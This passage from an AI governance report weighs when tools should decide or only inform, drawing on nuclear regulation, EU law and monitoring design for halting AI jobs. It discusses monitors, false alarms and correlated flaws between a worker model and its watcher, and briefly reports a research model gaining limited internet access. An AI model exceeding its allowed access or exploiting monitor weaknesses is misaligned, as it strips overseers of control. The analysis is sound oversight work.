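The reference comes from a process the organisation has already validated, and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI recommends assigning 80 inspectors to cyber incidents and the agency's usual method recommends 40. If α is 0.25, the agency assigns 50.

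The organisation uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the conditions it faces. It then chooses α to maximise expected benefit minus penalties for risk, departing from the reference and intervening. One penalty is α multiplied by a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which is high when beliefs are uncertain, are changing fast and concern large losses. This penalty is zero when the AI has no authority (α = 0). Dixon also keeps the AI's reported confidence separate from its measured reliability, so that an AI system can't gain authority just by reporting high confidence.

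Dixon compared the method with five simpler ones, such as a fixed α and a confidence threshold, on synthetic data. Dixon's method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a method that quickly falls back on the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor. The scoring used the objective that Dixon's method is built to maximise, which gave it an advantage. Dixon's method was also competitive in a replay of historical financial markets.

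Financial markets suit this method unusually well because prices give daily feedback and an investor can partly follow a recommendation. A company can't partly release a model, although releasing it to a quarter of its customers comes close. The company would also need a validated reference process for releases, and someone would have to set the size of each penalty. The method is most promising for repeated decisions about quantities, such as how many reports to inspect or how many staff to assign.

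### What nuclear regulators do with a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used computed risk estimates for decades without basing its decisions on them alone. Most of its rules predate such estimates and rest on experience, tests and expert judgement. The first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents appeared in 1975, and in 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using these estimates more widely.

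The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes two ways to use a risk assessment in a decision. A "risk-based" decision depends only on the assessment's numerical results. In a "risk-informed" decision, officials consider those results together with other factors. In this report's terms, the assessment replaces judgement in the first case and supports it in the second. The commission rejected the risk-based approach for reactors because the assessments were too uncertain and, in particular, might be incomplete. It still allowed calculations to show that a plant meets certain fixed criteria, such as limits on radiation doses.

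Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), applies this to owners who want to change the terms on which the NRC licensed a plant, for example by testing some valves less often. The guide has five principles:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one.
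3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

Only the fourth has numerical criteria. The main one uses core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core:

| Increase, per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
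| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years and a proposed change would add 3. The request falls in the middle row, and the new total of 43 is below 100, so the NRC will consider it. The owner still has to satisfy the other four principles. If the change left two backup systems dependent on the same pump, officials could refuse it for weakening defence in depth even though the computed increase was small.

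The guide calls the lines between these categories "intentionally blurry" to show that the NRC has discretion. Its staff examine a request more closely the nearer it is to a line. They also say that an owner who bundles several changes together should not offset a higher risk from common events, such as a ruptured tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

The numerical limits become strict when owners approve their own changes, and an owner who exceeds them has to ask the NRC. It seems right to give the NRC more discretion than the owner, since only the owner has a stake in the result.

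Defence in depth also covers what the calculation leaves out, because an extra barrier can help against a failure that nobody predicted. The NRC acknowledges that it is difficult, if not impossible, to quantify a risk that nobody has analysed, and that analysts cannot yet explicitly model how the quality of a plant's management affects its safety.

Critics doubt that the calculations deserve even this limited role. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but in later ones it was only twice as likely. The group also objects that the NRC has used such numbers to let owners cut back on tests and inspections. A discrepancy that large supports the NRC's refusal to base decisions on the numbers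 alone, but a flawed number can weaken safety even when it is only one consideration among several.

### Moving the line in 2026

The boundary in nuclear regulation is now moving. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. One part would let owners use computed risks to show that a change is minor enough to make without asking the agency first. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's assurance that this would supplement the existing engineering analysis, not "replace or supplant" it. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

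The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, support the change. According to their *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), early reviews of this kind did not use such numbers because people had too little experience with risk assessment, which has since matured. Under the proposal, a change at a plant would have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins. It could raise the plant's core damage frequency by at most 0.5 per million reactor-years, half the lowest limit in the 2018 guide, and the plant's total would have to stay below 100 per million.

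The NRC made the proposal partly because of the evidence, but also because a presidential order of May 2025 told it to rewrite its rules and because it wants to help add power to the grid. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that rewriting so many rules so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing requirements could create new safety problems. The committee was also more cautious about new reactor designs, which have little operating history.

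Frontier AI has even less, and its possible failures are harder to list than a reactor's. Unlike faults in a pump, attackers study an AI system's safeguards and adapt to them. An AI company may also replace its best model within months, while a reactor runs for decades with the same basic design. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI to this pace of change.

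The institutions differ too. The NRC can hold an owner's risk assessment to a published engineering standard. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term and experts have not agreed on what it means. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a company that calculated a risk near a limit would not have to persuade a licensing official to accept it.

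AI regulators therefore can't borrow the NRC's numbers, and AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage to count. They can still borrow the structure, in which a number determines how closely officials look and other requirements apply regardless. They would need to check that the layers of defence are separate. If a company uses one model to do the work and a closely related one to watch for misconduct, both may have the same flaw.

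### What European law requires

Two European laws already require human involvement in some automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For most uses of AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or bodies, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

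The Act originally required most high-risk systems to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make automated decisions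 easier to justify when a contract requires them.

The word "solely" leaves a gap for decisions that a person signs automatically, as Green warned. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even when a person at the lender signs the final decision.

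Neither article requires a person to approve the release of a frontier model. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, and a release is a decision about a product. Article 14 governs how people oversee high-risk systems in use, not how a company decides to launch a general-purpose model. Any legal objection to a company letting a test score decide its releases would need a different basis.

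### Six criteria

The ways the expected-loss rule fails suggest what to ask about each task. We can know a tool's error rate only if someone can check its output and feedback arrives soon enough to matter. The measured rate may not last if companies or attackers can game the tool. How much harm a mistake does depends on whether it can be reversed. If people disagree about values, they may not agree on what counts as a mistake, and a low error rate then proves little. Some decisions need a person who can answer for them, however accurate the tool is.

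The table applies these criteria to common tasks in AI governance. It lists risk estimation separately for frequent and rare events because the criteria give opposite answers for the two.

| Task | Output checkable? | Feedback? | Reversible? | Open to gaming? | Values contested? | Answerable person needed? | Tool's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting training compute | Yes, from records | Fast | Yes | Somewhat | Little, once rules define the count | Only for the rules | Settles the count |
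| Sorting incident reports | Yes, by sampling | Days or weeks | Mostly | Yes | Somewhat | For the cut-off | Settles routine cases |
| Estimating frequent harms | Yes, later | Months | Yes | Somewhat | Little | For how officials use it | Settles the estimate |
| Estimating rare catastrophes | No | Almost none | Depends on its use | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Informs |
| Setting a threshold | Only in part | Slow | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Informs |
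| Approving a release | Only in part | Partial, and only after release | Not once the weights are public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Informs, and may block |
| Halting a system | Often, afterwards | Hours or days | Usually | Yes | Little in an emergency | For the restart | May stop it |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one bad answer can be enough to rule out replacing human judgement. A release of model weights is irreversible, for example, and quick feedback afterwards can't make up for that. Other bad answers can be remedied. Auditors can compare a company's count of training operations with its electricity and hardware records, which makes the count harder to game. If an agency lets a tool sort its reports, officials can read a random 5% of those marked routine. Without that sample, nobody would learn about the serious cases the tool had missed, and it would seem more accurate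 than it was.

Officials can leave estimates of frequent harms to a tool only if they keep the decision that uses those estimates. If a law imposes a penalty whenever the estimate passes 5%, the tool's estimate also determines whether the penalty applies. The estimate and the penalty would then have to count as one task in the table, with the stricter of their answers.

Thresholds can formally be reversed, but this becomes hard once companies build products and lawyers write contracts around them. Ziosi and colleagues note that people set the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, which also determines which impacts get attention and who takes part. A tool can calculate how each possible threshold would have affected last year's models, but it can't determine whose losses should count.

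A regulator could also divide a single task between tools and people. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which calls for judgement. An AI regulator could likewise let tools decide the clear cases at both ends and give people more time for the middle, provided the risk estimates were accurate enough to tell the ends apart. The estimates are probably accurate enough for incident reports, but they are not accurate enough for catastrophic risk from a new model.

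### Letting tools stop but not permit

The table gives tools more power to stop things than to allow them. A tool can block a release or halt a system by itself, but only a person can approve a release or restart the system. This is because people can usually undo an unnecessary stop but may never be able to undo a wrong permission.

Suppose leaders would approve 20% of dangerous models and reject 10% of safe ones, while a tool would miss 10% of dangerous models and block 15% of safe ones. If their errors are independent and either can block a release, only 2% of dangerous models get through, but 23.5% of safe ones are held back. Compared with the leaders alone, adding the tool stops a further 18% of dangerous models and 13.5% of safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, adding the tool is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 14 times as much harm as withholding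 a safe one. That condition is easily met when the risk is a catastrophe, but not when it is slightly worse emails.

Halting a running system depends much more on speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop the model output of a training or evaluation job within 35 seconds of a halt order. If a person takes 20 minutes to notice and investigate an alarm before giving that order, those 20 minutes make up nearly all the delay. Letting a monitoring program give the order would remove most of that delay, but every false alarm would then halt the job.

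Those false alarms could easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, and one job in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches every dangerous job but wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000. In ten days it will halt about 100 harmless jobs and one dangerous one. If each needless halt costs $2,000, the company pays about $200,000 for each dangerous job it stops. That is a low price for stopping a break-in at a hospital, but a high one for preventing wasted computing time. The company could save money by pausing most flagged jobs for a few minutes while a person reviews them, and reserving long halts for the most serious alarms.

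False alarms also weaken human review, because an engineer who has restarted 100 harmless jobs will be tempted to restart the next one without checking it. Since restarting a job permits it, the asymmetric rule then provides no protection. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for each restart and planting a few test jobs that look dangerous. Restarts after serious incidents should take longer. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

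Stopping can also be unsafe. Halting an AI system that defends a hospital's network may let attackers in, and they may set off the alarm for that purpose. A tool that blocks a software update leaves in place the flaw the update would fix. The asymmetric rule works only where people have checked that the stopped state is safe and have prepared something to take over. Where they haven't, the tool should switch to a safer mode or call a person.

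Even a justified automatic stop replaces human judgement until somebody has the power and time to reverse it. A company can limit this by requiring a named person to review each stop within a fixed period. If that person misses the deadline, the system should stay off, because an automatic restart would let it run again without human approval.

### Evidence for moving the line

The best evidence for giving a tool authority comes from first running it alongside the officials who already make the decisions. The officials decide as usual, the tool's answers go into a sealed record, and the agency later compares both with what happened. The agency should plant test cases of the kinds that matter most, because a tool can handle a thousand easy reports correctly and still miss a rare serious one. It should also measure how often the tool and the officials make the same mistakes.

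The agency needs to run a second trial after announcing that the tool will decide, because people may then start writing their reports to suit it. If the error rate rises sharply, the first trial measured the tool under conditions that no longer exist. The agency should also decide in advance what would make it take authority back from the tool, such as two missed emergencies in a year, and keep enough trained staff to do the work if that happens.

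Success at other tasks is weaker evidence than a trial on the task itself. A system that proves famous theorems may be worth testing on sorting incidents, but its proofs don't show that it can sort them. When people keep a task because they want someone to be accountable for it, accuracy alone isn't enough to hand it to a tool, and a legislature would have to consent to the change.

Koessler and colleagues expect that companies could rely more on risk thresholds if risk estimates improve. In nuclear power, the proposal to let owners use risk estimates to approve their own minor changes came 51 years after the first systematic estimate. AI governance need not take as long for tasks with quick feedback, because a sorting tool can handle more cases in a week than a reactor does in its lifetime. But when a developer updates a tool, the new version may make different mistakes, so it should go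 back to trial before it settles any more cases.
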